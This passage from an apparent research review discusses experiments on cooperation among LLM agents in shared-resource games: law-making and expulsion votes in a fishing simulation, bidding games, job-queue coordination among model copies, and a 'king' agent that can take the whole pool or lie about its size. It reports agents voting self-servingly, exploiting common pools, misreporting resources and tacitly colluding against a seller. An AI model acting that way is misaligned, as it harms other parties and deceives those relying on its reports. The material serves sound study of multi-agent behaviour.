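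It isn't clear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from leadership. The groups without leaders contained only agents with neutral instructions, while the groups with leaders included agents that Faulkner and colleagues had told to care about the group. Adding the same agents without making them leaders would separate the two effects.

An election is somewhat like tit-for-tat because voters can punish a leader for the last round's results. It does not directly punish an ordinary agent that ignores the policy. But the leader sees what each agent caught and writes a report on it, which may be untruthful, so an agent that cheats risks public criticism in the discussion that follows.

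Rehm let all the agents make laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, and the system runs it on a copy of the game to show the other agents what it would do. If a majority votes for it, the law applies for the remaining rounds. A law can cap catches, fine agents that exceed the cap, move savings between agents or expel a member.

When fish were plentiful, the number of groups that survived intact rose from 21 to 30 out of 40. This difference is large but uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made. There was no clear benefit when fish were scarce.

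Retaliation couldn't have solved the scarce version either. At its smallest, the lake yields 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents, but five agents need 35. Even if everyone behaves perfectly, the group has to remove someone, let someone starve or bring in resources from elsewhere.

The agents saw this and often proposed expulsions. Laws that would expel a named agent, according to the preview, made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of caps on catches. Self-interest was part of the reason. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% of the time when they named Qwen itself.

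How the ballot presented the law also mattered. Rehm asked voters about slightly different versions of one law. When the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, 8% of votes were in favour, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Voters who could read the full code still treated the two versions differently.

Expulsion may work less well when it comes late, though. In the seven runs where the first expulsion came in rounds 0 to 2, the fishery lasted and nobody starved. Only one of six runs where it came in round 6 or later had that outcome. These are small numbers, and groups that passed laws early may already have been in better shape.

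Longer reasoning and a treasury of 100 units produced the same survival rate. All eleven successful groups with longer reasoning had expelled somebody, while ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five members. The shortage is at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, so the treasury was big enough to save every group that fished sustainably, but the agents still failed in 29 of the 40 runs with a treasury.

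### Retaliation that needs a name

A fine for catching too much is the closest to tit-for-tat of the laws that Rehm's agents could pass. Like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, it applies only to the agent that broke the rule. Rehm compared groups with and without laws, but didn't measure the effect of fines separately from that of caps.

Reputation also requires agents to know who did what. GovSim publishes every catch, but Piatti and colleagues didn't run a version that kept catches secret. The best comparison is a different kind of game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026). Agents running on Gemini Pro bid for network capacity. Each pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it.

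Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each ends up with 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but ends up with 0.9. Either agent can then gain by raising its bid to about 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1, which earns it 1.21 and leaves the other with 0.35.

When told to maximise their profit in the current round, the agents ended up at the equilibrium. When told to maximise it over several rounds, they changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on where they started. A third prompt explained why low bids would benefit everyone and told the agents to match a low bid and punish exploitation with a high one. With this prompt, they reached the low-bid outcome. The prompt is close to an instruction to play tit-for-tat, so the experiment shows that these agents can follow the rule but provides little evidence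 about whether they would adopt it unprompted.

Agents could also return to restraint after retaliating. In a similar game about how much to produce, Yao and colleagues made one agent's opponent overproduce in round 6. The agent raised its output from 3.75 to 5 units, then went back to 3.75 once the opponent had cut production. In the last round, with no later rounds to consider, it chose the most profitable option.

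Larger groups cooperated in much the same way when they could see everyone's actions, but behaved erratically when they could see only the total. The total is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff, but it doesn't show who cheated. The households in the energy study had even less information, and Willis and colleagues' players saw only how many others had held back.

The agents cooperated in a setting that made cooperation easy. The capacity renews each round whatever they do, so retaliating doesn't deplete it. Their restraint also harmed whoever was selling the capacity, as in Anthropic's price-fixing test.

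Some of the strategies in Willis and colleagues' public goods game look like a group version of tit-for-tat. On average, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT were closest to cooperating if at least one of three others had cooperated in the last round, while Gemini's were closest to cooperating only if all three had. In the common-pool game, however, the strategies seemed to depend mainly on how much of the resource was left. An agent that watches the stock will cut back when the stock runs low, whoever caused the shortage, and a greedy partner can take advantage of that.

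A norm can also hold without a formal penalty, if newcomers learn it. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into sustainable fishing, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the equality score from 94 to 72. The original four could only try to persuade the newcomer, which worked in some groups. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in month 4 and reduced it after the others had talked to it.

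### Getting copies to act differently

None of these remedies deals with copies of a model that all produce the same idea. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for using a shared system, but it didn't rerun the job queue with such a forum.

Its other experiments had mixed results. In one, 45 agents with identical instructions searched 15 software projects for security flaws, used a forum to coordinate, and specialised in different kinds of flaw. In another, agents had to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two projects, even though they could talk to each other. When agents had to build a computer game together, assigning them roles as programmers, art directors or testers made little difference, and the games were bad every time.

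Agents could share the job queue more simply by asking at random. If 30 agents want one slot and all ask at every opportunity, they always collide, but if each asks with a probability of 1 in 30, exactly one asks about 37% of the time. Computer networks use the same idea when devices wait a random time before trying again.

The random number should come from outside the model, because an agent asked to "pick a random moment" may well pick the same one as its copies. A numbered rota would waste even fewer slots, provided that the numbers don't depend on the agents' own judgement. Both methods work like the signal in a correlated equilibrium. Neither responds to past conduct, and an agent that ignores the signal can still flood the queue.

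### When one agent can take everything

So far, all the agents had equal or nearly equal power over the pool. Borah also gave one of the four agents more power. A boss moves after the other three and sees what they took, but has the same $30 limit. A king moves last and can take whatever is left. In a final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of five runs that lasted twelve rounds.

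| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only five runs in each cell, a difference between 40% and 60% could easily be luck. GPT-5's drop from 100% to 0% is less likely to be. Newer models don't all show this drop, since Gemini 3.1 Flash also survived every run with a king.

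Emptying the pool was a poor strategy even for a selfish king. If the three other agents take $15 each, $75 is left. A king that also takes $15 earns 20 points, and the pool is full again in the next round, so the king can earn 240 points over twelve rounds. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points once and then nothing. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool never got past the first round. In a run that lasted, GPT-4o's king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is roughly what a patient, selfish agent would do.

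The other three agents have no good way to discipline a king. The king moves after they have chosen, so they can respond only in the next round, if there is one. They could then take the maximum of $30 each, leaving the king at most $30. But even if the king took nothing, the pool would regrow only to $60, so punishing the king would halve the pool for everyone.
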